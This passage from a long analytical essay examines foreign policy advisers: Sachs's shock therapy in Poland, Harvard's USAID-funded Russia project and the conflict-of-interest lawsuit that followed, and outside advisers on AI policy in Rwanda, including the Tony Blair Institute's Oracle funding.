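Sachs remained a part-time adviser through 1991 and never had to stand for election. Smolar, a president of the Batory Foundation, says in the interview *Jeffrey Sachs* that Poles have mostly forgotten Sachs. He says the exception is the far right, which remembers Sachs and Soros for imposing "terrible colonial conditions" on the country. Dudek's evidence that Poles wrote most of the programme counts strongly against the far right's account, though the IMF limited their choices.

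### Was the shock too severe?

Sachs argues that the programme succeeded. Poland's economy was growing solidly by 1992 and later did better than that of any other former communist country in the region. He thinks slower reform would have left shortages and inflation in place, and that Poland could not have kept its currency stable without foreign help.

He also thinks the official figures exaggerate the recession. Statisticians missed many new private businesses, and a fall in real wages means less when the old wages could not buy goods that were missing from the shops. One later study estimated that output fell by 7 per cent over the first years of reform, compared with the official figure of 18 per cent.

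Grzegorz Kolodko and the Italian economist Mario Nuti reply that people who had once queued for goods were now looking for work. They cite World Bank figures showing that the share of Poles in poverty rose from 6 per cent in the late 1980s to 16 per cent in 1993. They accept that Poland had to switch to a market economy in 1989 and that some measures had to be sudden, but argue that several were much stronger than necessary:

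- The government cut average tariffs from 18.3 to 5.5 per cent in 1990, then raised them back to 18.4 per cent by August 1991.
- It made the zloty too cheap, so that the average monthly wage in January 1990 was worth only about $50. Expensive imports pushed up prices and gave Polish monopolies less competition.
- It planned credit for lower inflation than actually occurred, so businesses could borrow less in real terms than it had intended.

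The budget for 1990 supports them. The government had planned a deficit of 1 per cent of output but ended the year with a surplus of about 3 per cent, so the squeeze was tighter than its designers wanted. Bruno, a foreign expert, had favoured a gentler exchange rate of about 7,000 zlotys to the dollar, which Gomułka later said would have meant lower inflation and probably a smaller fall in real wages. Dudek reports that Balcerowicz did not dare go that far. He feared above all that the programme would fail to stop hyperinflation, which was reasonable given such small reserves.

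Kolodko and Nuti are less convincing when they credit a change of policy for the boom after 1993. Kolodko was finance minister from April 1994 to February 1997, and Nuti advised him, so both had a stake in that conclusion. Their table shows output growing again in 1992 and growing faster in 1993, before Kolodko took office. His government did more to promote investment and negotiated wages with employers and unions. Growth then accelerated, and unemployment finally fell. These policies may well have helped a recovery that had already begun.

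The economists Amit Bhaduri and Kazimierz Łaski went further than other critics, comparing the slump in Eastern Europe to the depression of the 1930s and blaming it on austerity. Kolodko and Nuti think austerity caused Poland's slump only in the first eight months of 1990. Part of the later decline came from the collapse of trade with the Soviet bloc, which a looser Polish budget could not have prevented.

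## Harvard's advisory project in Russia

In November 1991 Yegor Gaidar, the deputy prime minister who ran economic policy for President Boris Yeltsin, invited Jeffrey Sachs and David Lipton to Moscow because of their work in Poland. Sachs advised on inflation, the budget and the currency. Another Harvard economist, Andrei Shleifer, worked on privatisation. The United States government paid for Shleifer's project, and in 2000 it sued him and Harvard over investments he and a colleague had made in Russia.

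Shleifer was born in Moscow and had emigrated as a teenager. According to *How Harvard lost Russia* (McClintick, 2006), a magazine investigation based largely on court records, the World Bank had sent him back to Moscow while his mentor, Lawrence Summers, was the bank's chief economist. Summers later helped direct American policy towards Russia at the US Treasury.

Sachs asked Western governments to give Russia a currency stabilisation fund and relief from debt payments, as they had done for Poland. He recalls in *What I did in Russia* that they refused, and he stopped advising the Russian government in January 1994. The following year he became director of the Harvard institute that ran Shleifer's project. The two men did not get on, and Shleifer told his chief assistant in Moscow not to speak to Sachs. McClintick found that Sachs knew nothing about the investments but had warned Shleifer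 to check the project's Russian employees carefully.

### How Harvard came to oversee American aid

Congress authorised a large programme of aid to Russia in October 1992. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had to run it, but lacked the contacts and expertise. The Harvard Institute for International Development had advised governments in countries such as Indonesia and Kenya, and was already working with Yeltsin's reformers.

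The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the project in *Harvard Institute for International Development's Work in Russia and Ukraine* (1996). GAO reported that USAID gave the institute $2.1 million in December 1992 without inviting other bids, then amended the agreement nine times, until the total reached $40.4 million. The largest increase, $20 million for legal reform in 1994, also went to Harvard without competition, although a University of Maryland centre was already doing similar work in Russia.

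GAO found that these awards were within the rules, which let USAID forgo competition if one organisation had a predominant capability because of its existing relationship with the country. Each award gave Harvard more time with the Russian reformers, which strengthened the case for giving it the next one and made it hard for others to catch up. The State Department told GAO that this reason would be less convincing in future because so many other specialists now knew Russia.

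Harvard also helped USAID manage its other contractors. The institute helped write the work orders for firms such as Price Waterhouse, Arthur Andersen and KPMG, and monitored their work. USAID paid these firms directly. Their work was worth more than $285 million, about seven times what Harvard received. GAO concluded that Harvard had "substantial control" over the American aid programme.

In 1995 USAID held a competition, partly to find an adviser for Russia's new securities commission. The commission's nominee on the selection panel ranked the bids instead of scoring them as USAID had asked. A USAID official converted her rankings into scores but made several arithmetic mistakes, which put the Stanford Research Institute ahead of Harvard by 76.7 to 76.4. GAO calculated that Harvard had actually won by 77.1 to 76.08. The head of the commission refused to accept the Stanford institute, so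 USAID cancelled the award and added $1.7 million to Harvard's existing agreement to cover some of the same costs. Although Harvard should have won the competition, a Russian official had shown that he could stop USAID from replacing an adviser he liked.

### Privatisation by voucher

Anatoly Chubais, a young economist from St Petersburg, headed the government's privatisation committee. Russia had about 225,000 state enterprises, and Gaidar estimated that selling them one at a time would take until "well into the 22nd century". Some managers were already transferring factories to themselves and their families, and the reformers feared that the communists might return to power and stop the sales.

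From 1992 the government gave each of Russia's 148 million citizens a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could sell their vouchers for cash or exchange them for shares. By the end of 1992, 46,000 enterprises, most of them small, were in private hands, and by June 1994 the government had privatised most state-owned enterprises. Poland, by contrast, freed prices quickly but sold its large firms slowly.

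To win over managers and workers, the government let them buy a majority of the shares in their firms on easy terms. Most firms chose this option. The option made the programme politically possible, but it left many factories under their old managers, with little new money and few outside owners to press for change.

Shleifer and Chubais worked closely on the programme. The Harvard institute also helped set up the Russian Privatization Center, which was meant to help the new private firms reorganise. American contractors working with the centre helped some firms cut costs. A project to build property records was less successful, and five of the nine participating cities rejected the contractors' system.

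### A stock market with few rules

Privatisation created millions of shares, but Russia had no orderly way to trade them. A broker who bought shares had to travel to the company's registrar and make sure it recorded the change of owner. Some brokers carried suitcases of cash to complete a deal. Many companies controlled their own registrars, so managers who disliked an outside investor could have the registrar refuse to record the purchase.

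The institute helped create the securities commission and recruited executives for its staff of experts. It also oversaw an American contractor's work on an electronic trading system, which cost USAID about $15 million. By October 1996, the brokers' association that owned the system had 328 members in 39 cities. About 40 to 50 per cent of Moscow's trading outside the exchanges went through the system, which no longer needed American money.

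The organisations that were supposed to complete trades by exchanging shares for payment did much worse. USAID spent about $14 million on five of them. In mid-1996 only the stock exchange in Vladivostok was active, with about 30 transactions a day, and the Moscow organisation was falling apart. The people involved blamed poor market conditions, taxes and political rivalries. Russia's central bank was competing with the commission for control of the market, and the Moscow organisation needed the central bank's approval to get a general banking licence.

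### Laws, decrees and the Chubais circle

American officials wanted the legal project to bring Yeltsin's office and the parliament together. A joint committee chose 19 areas in which a market economy needed laws. By June 1996 parliament had passed nine of these laws. Harvard was the main author of three and contributed to another three. The other three were parts of Russia's new Civil Code, which Russian lawyers had drafted with help from the Maryland centre. Harvard had spent $500,000 on its own version of the first part of the code, which Yeltsin's office rejected. Harvard and USAID denied that this work duplicated Maryland's, but GAO was not convinced.

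As parliament became more hostile to reform, the institute turned to presidential decrees, which did not need a vote. USAID said Harvard drafted hundreds of them in the project's first two years. The institute argued that opponents in parliament and the ministries could block any reform bill, and that a successful decree would put pressure on parliament to pass a similar law. But the American ambassador told GAO he had pushed for the joint committee because he was unhappy with the use of decrees during privatisation.

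A new decree could undo an earlier one, whereas a law that parliament had debated and passed would have been harder to undo. In August 1996, Yeltsin downgraded the securities commission by decree, and less than a month later he partly reversed that decision with another decree.

GAO called USAID's supervision of the legal project lax. The institute sent quarterly reports although its agreement required monthly ones, and the reports rarely compared results with goals. In 1994 Harvard's project manager suggested ten ways to measure success, but nobody added them to the work plan. GAO also found no sign that USAID had approved the switch to decrees.

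The project depended on a small group of people. Chubais and Dmitri Vasiliev moved from the privatisation committee to the securities commission, where Harvard advised them again. Jonathan Hay, a recent Harvard Law School graduate who ran the project in Moscow, went on holiday with Vasiliev. Chubais and Vasiliev wanted Harvard's advice and defended it, so by one test the project had strong local ownership, but Russia's elected parliament had much less say.

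Raising concerns inside this group was also difficult. Richard Bernard, an experienced American securities lawyer who ran the commission's staff of experts, told Hay in 1995 that a Russian official was corrupt. He had also learned that employees had created jobs for friends and relatives who did no work. According to McClintick, Hay replied that Bernard was not "with the program" and later arranged for him to lose his job.

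### The investments

The agreement with USAID barred employees from making loans to, or investing in, any business in a country to which they were "assigned". Harvard's own manual for staff overseas went further and banned investments of any kind in the country. In *United States v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2004), the federal judge Douglas Woodlock examined seven sets of transactions:

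| Date | Who invested | What they did | Did it break the USAID rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1994 | Shleifer | Put $200,000 into Russian shares and government debt through a company called Renova | Yes, as to the shares* |
| August 1994 | Shleifer | Paid $165,000 and $99,000 towards shares in two oil companies, in his father-in-law's name | Yes* |
| Summer 1994 | Hay | Gave Shleifer $66,000, part of which went into oil shares | Yes |
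| December 1995 | Hay | Put about $20,000 into a British fund that held only Russian shares | Yes |
| July 1996 | Hay | Put $50,000 into Russian government debt through his father | No |
| August 1996 | Hay | Lent $200,000, through his father and his girlfriend, to finance a depository for mutual funds | Yes |
| February 1997 | Shleifer | Lent $200,000 to Hay's girlfriend for her fund management company | Yes* |

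*If the rule applied to Shleifer, which the judge left for a jury to decide.

Shleifer's wife, Nancy Zimmerman, managed a hedge fund and took part in several of these deals. The rule covered only investments in a "business, profession, or occupation", so it allowed the purchase of government debt. Hay could therefore own the debt of the government he advised, even though he was involved in a study of the market for it.

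The last two transactions in the table were the most troubling, because Hay and Shleifer were advising the officials who regulated the businesses involved. In 1995 Yeltsin had ordered the securities commission to start licensing mutual funds. Hay's girlfriend, Elizabeth Hebert, ran a company called Pallada that wanted to offer a fund. Several large foreign firms, including Credit Suisse First Boston, were preparing to enter the same market.

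Russian rules required a mutual fund to keep its assets in a separate depository. An American company, Forum Financial, had a contract with the commission to set one up, but it ran into difficulties and withdrew. Julia Zagachin, Hebert's associate and a former employee of the Harvard project, wanted to buy Forum's share but did not have the $400,000 she needed. Hay's father sent that sum, half of which was Hay's own money, to Hebert, who lent it to Zagachin's company. In September 1996 Pallada became the first company in Russia to register a mutual fund.

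Hebert had drafted a memorandum that offered investors a stake in both the depository and Pallada. He promised an advantage over competitors because "the regulator wants us to be first". Hay read an early draft and pointed out that it omitted his own involvement and the commission's, so Hebert added both.

It is harder to show that the investments changed the advice. McClintick reports one suspicious case from 1995. Shleifer still held oil shares when he wrote to Russian officials in favour of including oil companies in a scheme that gave wealthy businessmen shares in state enterprises in return for loans to the government. An economist with no money in oil might have given the same advice, but the officials should have been told about his shares.

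Shleifer also received warnings. In August 1996 Summers, by then deputy secretary of the Treasury, told him to be careful because there was so much corruption in Russia. Later a lawyer for the project advised against Zimmerman investing in the depository, because it "wouldn't have looked right". Shleifer did not ask the lawyer whether he could invest in Russia himself.

### From suspension to lawsuit

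Janet Ballantyne, who headed USAID's office in Moscow, heard rumours about the investments and called in the agency's inspector general. In an oral history excerpted by Smith, she recalls that she did not tell the embassy first, because she knew its acting head would say no. He was furious because the embassy saw the Russian reformers as vital to American policy, so the only authority that could investigate the advisers had diplomatic reasons not to do so.

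USAID suspended the project around 20 May 1997, and the Russian government did the same within a day. On 23 May the Harvard institute dismissed Hay and removed Shleifer from the project, though he kept his professorship. USAID hoped to save some of the work but, according to Woodlock, closed the project on 6 June because the Russian government wanted it closed. Yet on 30 May the Russian reformers Chubais and Vasiliev had complained to Summers that the American refusal to fund the project was a hostile act.

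Prosecutors investigated for three years but never brought criminal charges. On 26 September 2000 the US government filed a civil suit against Harvard, Shleifer, Hay, Zimmerman and Hebert. The suit relied partly on the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. ABC News' *Feds Sue Harvard Over Russia Advisers* reported that the government wanted $120 million, and quoted the US Attorney, Donald Stern, who said the government had bargained for "a conflict-free, bias-free set of advisers". The judge dismissed the claims against Zimmerman and Hebert in 2001.

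### What the court decided

In his main ruling, on 28 June 2004, Woodlock found that Harvard had broken its contract because Hay had made forbidden investments while working on the project. Seward reports in *Harvard Settles Suit for $26.5M* that the ruling made the university liable for up to $34.8 million, the amount it had received after the first improper investments.

The fraud claims depended on certificates that Harvard regularly submitted to draw its money from USAID, stating that it had spent the funds in line with the conditions of the agreement. The certificates were false because the funds included Hay's salary, and the agreement did not allow Harvard to employ someone who invested in Russian businesses. Hay had approved project expenses while he held such investments, and the judge found that he had knowingly caused false claims. In law, "knowingly" included reckless disregard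 for the truth, so the government did not have to prove that Hay had read the rule.

Harvard was not liable for fraud, because the university had neither known about the investments nor recklessly ignored them. Woodlock added that the government would have had a better case if it had needed to prove only negligent supervision. He wrote that a more careful employer might have sent its staff a short memorandum about the rule and asked them to fill in a disclosure form.

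The judge found that Shleifer had conspired with Hay to finance the depository, and that this had caused false claims. But he rejected the charge that Shleifer had caused such claims on his own, because Shleifer had played no part in billing USAID. He also dismissed all the counts of ordinary fraud, which would have required knowingly false statements to the government.

Shleifer argued that the ban on investments did not apply to him. First, he said he was a consultant, not an employee. Woodlock pointed out that this would have left the head of the project free to invest in Russia while a clerk was not. He also noted that Harvard and Shleifer had both told the tax authorities that Shleifer was an employee. Second, Shleifer argued that he was not "assigned to" Russia, because he lived in Massachusetts and only visited. Woodlock found the phrase ambiguous, and in December 2004 a jury decided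 that Shleifer had been assigned to Russia.

The court never ruled on whether the advice was good. The government argued that the conflicts of interest had made it worthless, so Harvard should repay everything it had received since the investments began. Harvard and the other defendants replied that the government had to prove actual harm, and that the court should subtract the value of the work they had done. Woodlock left this question for a later hearing on damages, but the parties settled before he could decide it. Some accounts nonetheless treat the ruling as a verdict for one side or the other on the project's value.

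They announced their agreement on 3 August 2005:

| Party | Payment to the US government | Ban on USAID work |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | $26.5 million | None |
| Shleifer | $2 million | Two years |
| Hay | Up to $2 million, depending on his income | Five years |
| Zimmerman's firm (settled in 2004) | $1.5 million | None reported |

McClintick puts the minimum Hay would have to pay at $1 million, while Harvard Magazine's *Russia Case (and Dust) Settle* puts it at $500,000. None of the defendants admitted liability. Shleifer said he would have won in the end, but that his legal fees would have exceeded the settlement. In Harvard Gazette's *Harvard University reaches settlement agreement with USAID* (2005), the university's lawyer said the court had found "no institutional wrongdoing", although it had ruled that Harvard broke its contract.

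Shleifer's academic career did not suffer. In 1999, during the investigation, he won the John Bates Clark Medal, which goes to a leading American economist under 40. Harvard later gave him a named professorship. Summers, who became president of Harvard in 2001, said he had taken no part in the university's handling of the case, but he told a dean he wanted Shleifer to stay.

### Who could hold the advisers to account

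The United States could sue because it had paid for the project and had a contract with Harvard. Forum Financial, which said the advisers had misled it, also sued and received a settlement on undisclosed terms. Russians had no part in the US government's case, which centered on whether Harvard had met its obligations to USAID, and the money from that case went to the US government.

Russians may well have had reason to complain. A fund manager in Moscow might have asked why Pallada was the first to register a fund, and a citizen who had exchanged a voucher for oil shares might have objected that an architect of privatisation was also buying them. But neither had a contract with Harvard, and the fund manager's obvious recourse was to complain to the commission that Hay advised.

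The Russian government could end the project, and it did, so it had more power over its advisers than the Dominican government had over its American receiver. But the officials who could end the project had worked closely with the advisers for years and valued their help. The government also could not claim any of the money that the United States later recovered.

Nobody could question Kemmerer's secret retainer from Dillon, Read while he was advising his clients. In the Harvard case, by contrast, investigators could enforce a written American rule, and the court made public a great deal of evidence about the advisers' finances. Russians learned of the conflicts of interest through a rule that the Americans had written to protect their own money.

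### Was Russia a "normal country"?

In *A Normal Country*, a 2004 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Shleifer and the political scientist Daniel Treisman defended Russia's progress. They argued that critics should compare Russia with other middle-income countries, such as Mexico and Argentina, rather than with rich democracies. They said that corruption, powerful tycoons and political pressure on the press were common in middle-income countries. They also thought that official figures exaggerated the fall in output in the 1990s, because Soviet statistics had counted goods that nobody wanted and later statistics missed much of the unofficial economy.

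The comparison helps correct the idea that Russia's problems were unique. It does not show that the reforms worked, because Russia had been a middle-income country before they began. Shleifer also had an obvious stake in whether they had worked. In his book of the same title, he predicted that the institutions he had helped build would prevent a return to central planning. Russia has not returned to central planning so far, but the state took back much of the oil industry within a few years, and the country did not remain a democracy.

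The anthropologist Janine Wedel made the best-known case against the project in *Collision and Collusion* (1998). She argued that American aid meant to build neutral institutions had instead strengthened one political group, the circle around Chubais. Its members and their Harvard advisers moved between public and private roles and could speak for either government as it suited them, which made them hard to hold responsible. She also thought their reliance on decrees weakened the parliament that Russia needed. GAO's evidence supports much of her account, including Harvard's dependence on a few reformers and its use of decrees. But the reformers had real opponents, and more even-handed aid might have produced fewer reforms.

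Evidence from individual firms provides little support for privatisation in Russia. *The Productivity Effects of Privatization* (Brown, Earle and Telegdy, 2006) followed manufacturing firms in four countries for years before and after they were sold. It estimated that private ownership raised productivity by about 15 per cent in Romania, 8 per cent in Hungary and 2 per cent in Ukraine, but lowered it by about 3 per cent in Russia. The benefits in Russia took around five years to appear. Firms sold to foreign owners did much better in all four countries, which suggests that who received the shares mattered a great deal.

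The stock market was a more lasting achievement. Harvard Magazine's *HIID Denouement*, a summary of McClintick's article, accepts that the advisers helped launch Russia's main stock exchange, but says foreign observers thought the advisers' conduct and the project's collapse had badly damaged reform. On 30 May 1997, about ten days after the project's suspension, Chubais gave the central bank the right to license commercial banks to trade shares, a step that Vasiliev and his American advisers had long opposed.

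### Mass privatisation and male deaths

The most serious charge against Russian privatisation is that it caused deaths. Between 1991 and 1994, the life expectancy of Russian men fell from about 63 years to below 58. David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) looked for a link between privatisation and mortality across the former communist countries of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, published in *The Lancet*.

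They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as having carried out mass privatisation if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state enterprises within two years, through vouchers or giveaways to managers and workers. They tried to allow for other differences, including changes in income, the freeing of prices and trade, and conditions before the reforms.

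Stuckler and colleagues found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in male death rates (95 per cent confidence interval: 7.9 to 17.7 per cent). They suggested that unemployment was one cause, since mass privatisation was also associated with a 56 per cent rise in male unemployment. Soviet workplaces had often provided health care and other services, so a man who lost his job could lose these too. The researchers found no statistically significant rise in deaths in countries where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to a social organisation such as a club, church or union.

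Earle and the political scientist Scott Gehlbach reanalysed the data in 2010 and found that the link was fragile. It disappeared when they recalculated which countries had carried out mass privatisation and when, assumed that the policy took a short time to affect death rates, or allowed each country to have its own long-term trend in mortality. Allowing for these trends matters because a country where deaths were already rising quickly might have privatised quickly for unrelated reasons. Earle and Gehlbach also compared regions within Russia and found no evidence that privatisation had raised death rates in the early 1990s.

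Stuckler and colleagues stood by their result. Allowing for national trends can hide a real effect when there are only a few years of data, so this test alone does not refute it. The failure to find an effect within Russia is harder to dismiss, since regions of one country differ less from one another than Russia does from Slovenia, for example. Alcohol is another likely cause of the deaths. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking saved many lives in the late 1980s, and some of the men it saved probably died when vodka became cheap and plentiful again.

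The evidence does not show that mass privatisation caused a large part of Russia's mortality crisis, though privatisation may have contributed. Even if the estimate of 12.8 per cent is right, it is an average for all the countries that privatised this way. Chubais wanted rapid privatisation before Harvard received any American money, so the advisers would be responsible for at most part of the effect in Russia.

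## Outside advisers on national AI policy

Much of what the public knows about Harvard's work in Russia comes from an audit and a lawsuit. There is no comparable record yet for advice on AI policy, so it is harder to see who wrote what and who paid. More governments now want such advice. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) counts about 13 African countries that had an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a meeting of officials from 12 countries, reports that many of the region's regulators still have little technical capacity to assess AI risks.

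Rwanda is a useful example because it has dealt with a foreign aid agency and its contractor, with former British prime minister Tony Blair's institute, and with two of the largest AI companies.

### Who wrote Rwanda's AI policy

In 2020 Rwanda's ICT ministry and utilities regulator engaged The Future Society, a non-profit that promotes responsible use of AI, to help develop a national AI strategy. GIZ, the German government's development agency, managed the work through the FAIR Forward programme. The Future Society described the arrangement in the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Commons for Humanity* (2020). It had previously analysed countries' AI strategies with the World Bank, and was starting a programme to advise governments on writing their own. The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali, part of a network run by the World Economic Forum, also helped.

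The government approved the policy in April 2023. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation (2023) says in its summary of *The National AI Policy* that the ministry and the regulator developed the policy with support from these three bodies. The summary credits the regulator with the ethics guidelines but does not otherwise explain who drafted which part, or what the outside help cost. The French Treasury (Direction générale du Trésor) says in a note that German aid contributed to the writing.

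In 2020 The Future Society wrote, in a description of its project, that AI could "dramatically improve lives and livelihoods across Rwanda", but that the opportunities were "inextricably connected with serious risks". Rwanda's AI policy opens with nearly the same two sentences, without the word "serious". Ministry officials may have helped to write the adviser's description, but part of it clearly ended up in the government's policy.

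More than 120 people took part in the consultation, which included eight workshops, eight surveys and a series of interviews. That compares fairly well with larger countries, although their consultations were open calls for comment. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Workshops allow more discussion than open calls, but the organisers usually choose whom to invite. The ministry's summary does not record what participants objected to or what changed as a result.

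It is even harder to know what other Rwandans thought. President Paul Kagame won 99 per cent of the vote in 2024, and people who criticise his government take serious risks. An AI policy is probably safer to criticise than most subjects, but the lack of public opposition to it is weak evidence of consent.

### What the policy asks for

The ministry's plan lists 75 activities for the five years from 2023, each with a lead institution:

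| Priority area | Number of activities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | 21 | Apprenticeships, teacher training, visas for specialists |
| Infrastructure and computing | 18 | A cloud strategy, plans for a continental data centre |
| Data | 7 | Rules for sharing data |
| AI in the public sector | 10 | Procurement guidelines, hackathons, training for regulators |
| AI in the private sector | 12 | Five national AI projects, a fund for start-ups |
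| Ethics guidelines | 7 | A forum of regulators, test environments for new products |

Only the last seven activities deal mainly with preventing harm, and one of those is about joining international bodies. The total rises to 11, or about 15 per cent of the activities, if we include the registration and audit of cloud companies, guidance on privacy law and the training of regulators. The rest of the plan is about getting Rwandans to build, buy and use AI. None of the activities deals specifically with frontier AI, which is understandable because the advisers began work on the policy two years before ChatGPT appeared.

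Moses Mugisha, who heads a Rwandan law students' organisation, gives a different breakdown in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026). He estimates that skills make up roughly 70 per cent of the policy's content. The skills section contains only 28 per cent of the policy's activities, although some training appears under other headings. Mugisha defends the emphasis on skills, arguing that a regulator who does not understand an AI system cannot judge whether its maker has followed the rules. The ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, has said that the emphasis was deliberate.

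### What Rwanda has carried out

The policy called for a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry within a year, which would coordinate the other institutions and check their progress. CoinGeek's *Rwanda pushes for safe and responsible AI development* reported that the ministry had set up a national AI office. If so, the office cannot have had much independence or prominence, because when the cabinet approved a separate National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) described the agency as the country's first institution dedicated to AI.

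The agency's job is to speed up the development, adoption and governance of AI, and to attract investment. Mugisha points out that it can bring people together and guide strategy, but that its power to enforce compliance is less clear. Rwanda still has no binding duties specific to AI. For example, dealers already import cars with self-driving hardware, but the law does not settle who would be liable if a driver switched it on and hit someone. Mugisha wants an AI law modelled partly on the European Union's. The OECD suggests that countries with few regulators may do better to enforce their existing data protection and consumer rights laws before writing new ones.

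Training has made more progress. Damien Hanyurwimfura (2026), in *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence*, reports that the University of Rwanda, where he is a professor, has added AI courses and opened an AI laboratory with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre. He also finds that Rwanda has no clear means of enforcing its AI policy and too few staff to monitor compliance. Foreign partners tend to pay for individual projects, which limits how long the benefits last.

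Rwanda's plan included budgets and indicators, which many African strategies lack. But much of the money still comes from abroad. The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which develops AI tools for health, education and farming, has about 25 billion Rwandan francs (roughly $17 million) from partners such as the Gates Foundation. In October 2026 allAfrica reported that Kagame had appointed the hub's former director as chief operations officer of the new agency. At the hub, a Rwandan official gained experience running AI projects, though donors had some say in which projects he ran. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) found that most governments it surveyed relied on donors or general technology budgets to fund their AI work.

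### The advisers' interests in Rwanda

The Kigali centre had the clearest conflict of interest. It helped shape the policy, and the policy made it a lead or joint lead on six of the seven data activities. The Future Society had a reputation to build, since Rwanda was an early client of its new programme. GIZ had an interest in showing German taxpayers a finished policy. None of these interests was secret, and there is no evidence that they distorted the advice. The centre was one of the few bodies in Rwanda with relevant experience, so the government might well have given it the same work anyway.

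Kemmerer gave five countries almost the same laws. The Future Society also advised more than one country. Soon after its work in Rwanda, it became the "service contractor" for Ghana's national AI strategy, according to a GIZ playbook on AI policy (2025). Officials and advisers drafted that strategy in 2022. Both countries proposed a Responsible AI Office, but in UCD's *AI policies in Africa* (2025), Thompson Kwarkye compares their policies and finds substantial differences. Rwanda treats control of data as a matter of national security and is "defensive" towards foreign technology powers, while Ghana is "accommodative" and hopes to attract their investment. These differences suggest that each government had real influence over its own policy.

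They also had different results. Ghana's government had still not formally enacted its strategy in February 2025, more than two years after the drafters finished it, and a new minister had promised to review it. GIZ warns in the same playbook that governments often fail to carry out policies because nobody considered funding during drafting. Rwanda's leaders kept working on their AI policy after the advisers had gone, which is good evidence of ownership but does not show that they needed the advisers.

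It is less clear who could hold the advisers accountable. The ministry could reject any draft. GIZ could presumably penalise The Future Society for poor work, if it was the paying client. A Rwandan citizen who thought the policy gave too little attention to surveillance could complain to the ministry but had no claim on either adviser. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* raises the longer-term concern that officials who treat AI as wholly unlike other technology may become even more dependent on consultants.

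### The Tony Blair Institute and Larry Ellison's money

Blair's institute works on a much larger scale, with more than 900 staff working with governments in at least 45 countries. It has been in Rwanda for more than 15 years. Its biggest known donor is Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud computing to many governments.

Geoghegan and Bulman (2025), in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, report that Ellison's personal foundation has given or pledged the institute at least £257 million since 2021, more than twice its 2023 turnover of $145.3 million. They put the income of two British think tanks, Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, at £4.3 million. Blair takes no salary from the institute, but its highest-paid employee earned $1.26 million in 2023, up from $400,000 in 2018.

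Their article in the *New Statesman* came out of an investigation by two newsrooms, Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale. Reporters interviewed 29 current and former staff, most of them anonymously, and obtained government documents under Britain's freedom of information law. They found that the institute and Oracle had held joint retreats, that one person sat on both boards, and that an institute employee's job was "scaling and managing" the partnership. Former staff said that people from Oracle scheduled meetings with them to look for opportunities. One said the work felt like "tech sales and tech PR". Geoghegan and Bulman do not suggest that anyone broke the law.

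The institute replied that it and Oracle are "two separate entities" and that it does not promote the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology company. It said that governments alone choose their suppliers and that it takes no part in procurement. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, said there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced". The institute also pointed out that Ellison is one of many major funders. Oracle and Ellison's foundation did not respond to the reporters.

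Macon-Cooney's denial is hard to accept, because the institute advises governments on data systems while taking very large sums from the founder of a company that sells them. Ring-fencing can stop a donor from directing a particular project, but staff can still know whose money pays for much of the organisation, and managers can still worry about the next donation.

### Whether the institute's advice favours Oracle

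Some of the published advice suited Oracle. In an August 2024 paper on Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the institute saw "good reasons" to build new digital health records on an existing system run by Oracle. It described using a system run by Palantir, a rival, as "a controversial option". This is the most direct evidence of this, because the institute compared two suppliers and favoured its donor's company. The judgement may still have been right, since Palantir was controversial in Britain and building on an existing system can save money.

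Other examples are weaker. In February 2025 Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that NHS data was too "fragmented", and two weeks later the institute published a report that used the same word about Britain's data. Many people who have never met Ellison also call NHS data fragmented. The institute also proposed linking records from the NHS, the welfare department and the tax authority, all of which are Oracle customers. But Oracle has held hundreds of British government contracts, so almost any plan for government data would involve some of its customers.

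The government's ten-year health plan included two of the institute's main proposals: a single point of access to health data, and an organisation outside the NHS to host it. The government chose the Wellcome charity as host. Oracle may still win business from the plan, but its competitors may too.

Documents show that Blair himself encouraged the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to meet another of Ellison's ventures, the Ellison Institute of Technology, a for-profit research company in Oxford. This shows Blair using his access to a minister on his donor's behalf, though it does not contradict the Tony Blair Institute's statement about Oracle.

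The evidence on the institute's work in poorer countries comes mainly from former staff. They said that one broad programme in Nairobi had shrunk to promoting Oracle's technology, and that Kenyan officials heard about the company so often that they joked about "Uncle Larry". Some feared that governments would accept free cloud services and then be unable to leave when the charges began. Rwanda had already had trouble of this kind. In 2021 its government sought bids for a new database system because of the "very high cost" of support and licences for Oracle's, so the institute's advice in Kigali, whatever it was, did not stop the government from looking for a cheaper supplier.

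The evidence that the institute favours technology in general is stronger. In 2020 it offered technology-related support to one in five of the countries it worked with, and by 2022 to more than four in five. The pandemic explains some of the increase, since governments wanted digital systems for vaccination. But two employees recalled that sections on risk disappeared from their draft reports. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a former data analyst, said that senior colleagues dismissed his concerns about power supplies and cybersecurity in African countries.

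Ellison's money cannot explain all of this enthusiasm. In 2020, before the largest donations, the institute was working on a draft AI policy for Ethiopia, which was close to civil war. The draft recommended the country as a place to test self-driving cars, partly for its varied terrain. One author questioned the idea in a margin comment. Blair seems to believe sincerely in what he recommends, and Ellison may have chosen to fund him for that reason. If so, the donations mainly helped the institute spread its views much more widely than other advisers could, and did less to change them.

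Ministers in many countries have welcomed the institute's help, partly because it costs them little. In Britain, the institute paid the salary of a staff member who joined the small government team working on a national AI plan. But a department has less control over an adviser paid by someone else than over its own employees.

### AI companies as advisers

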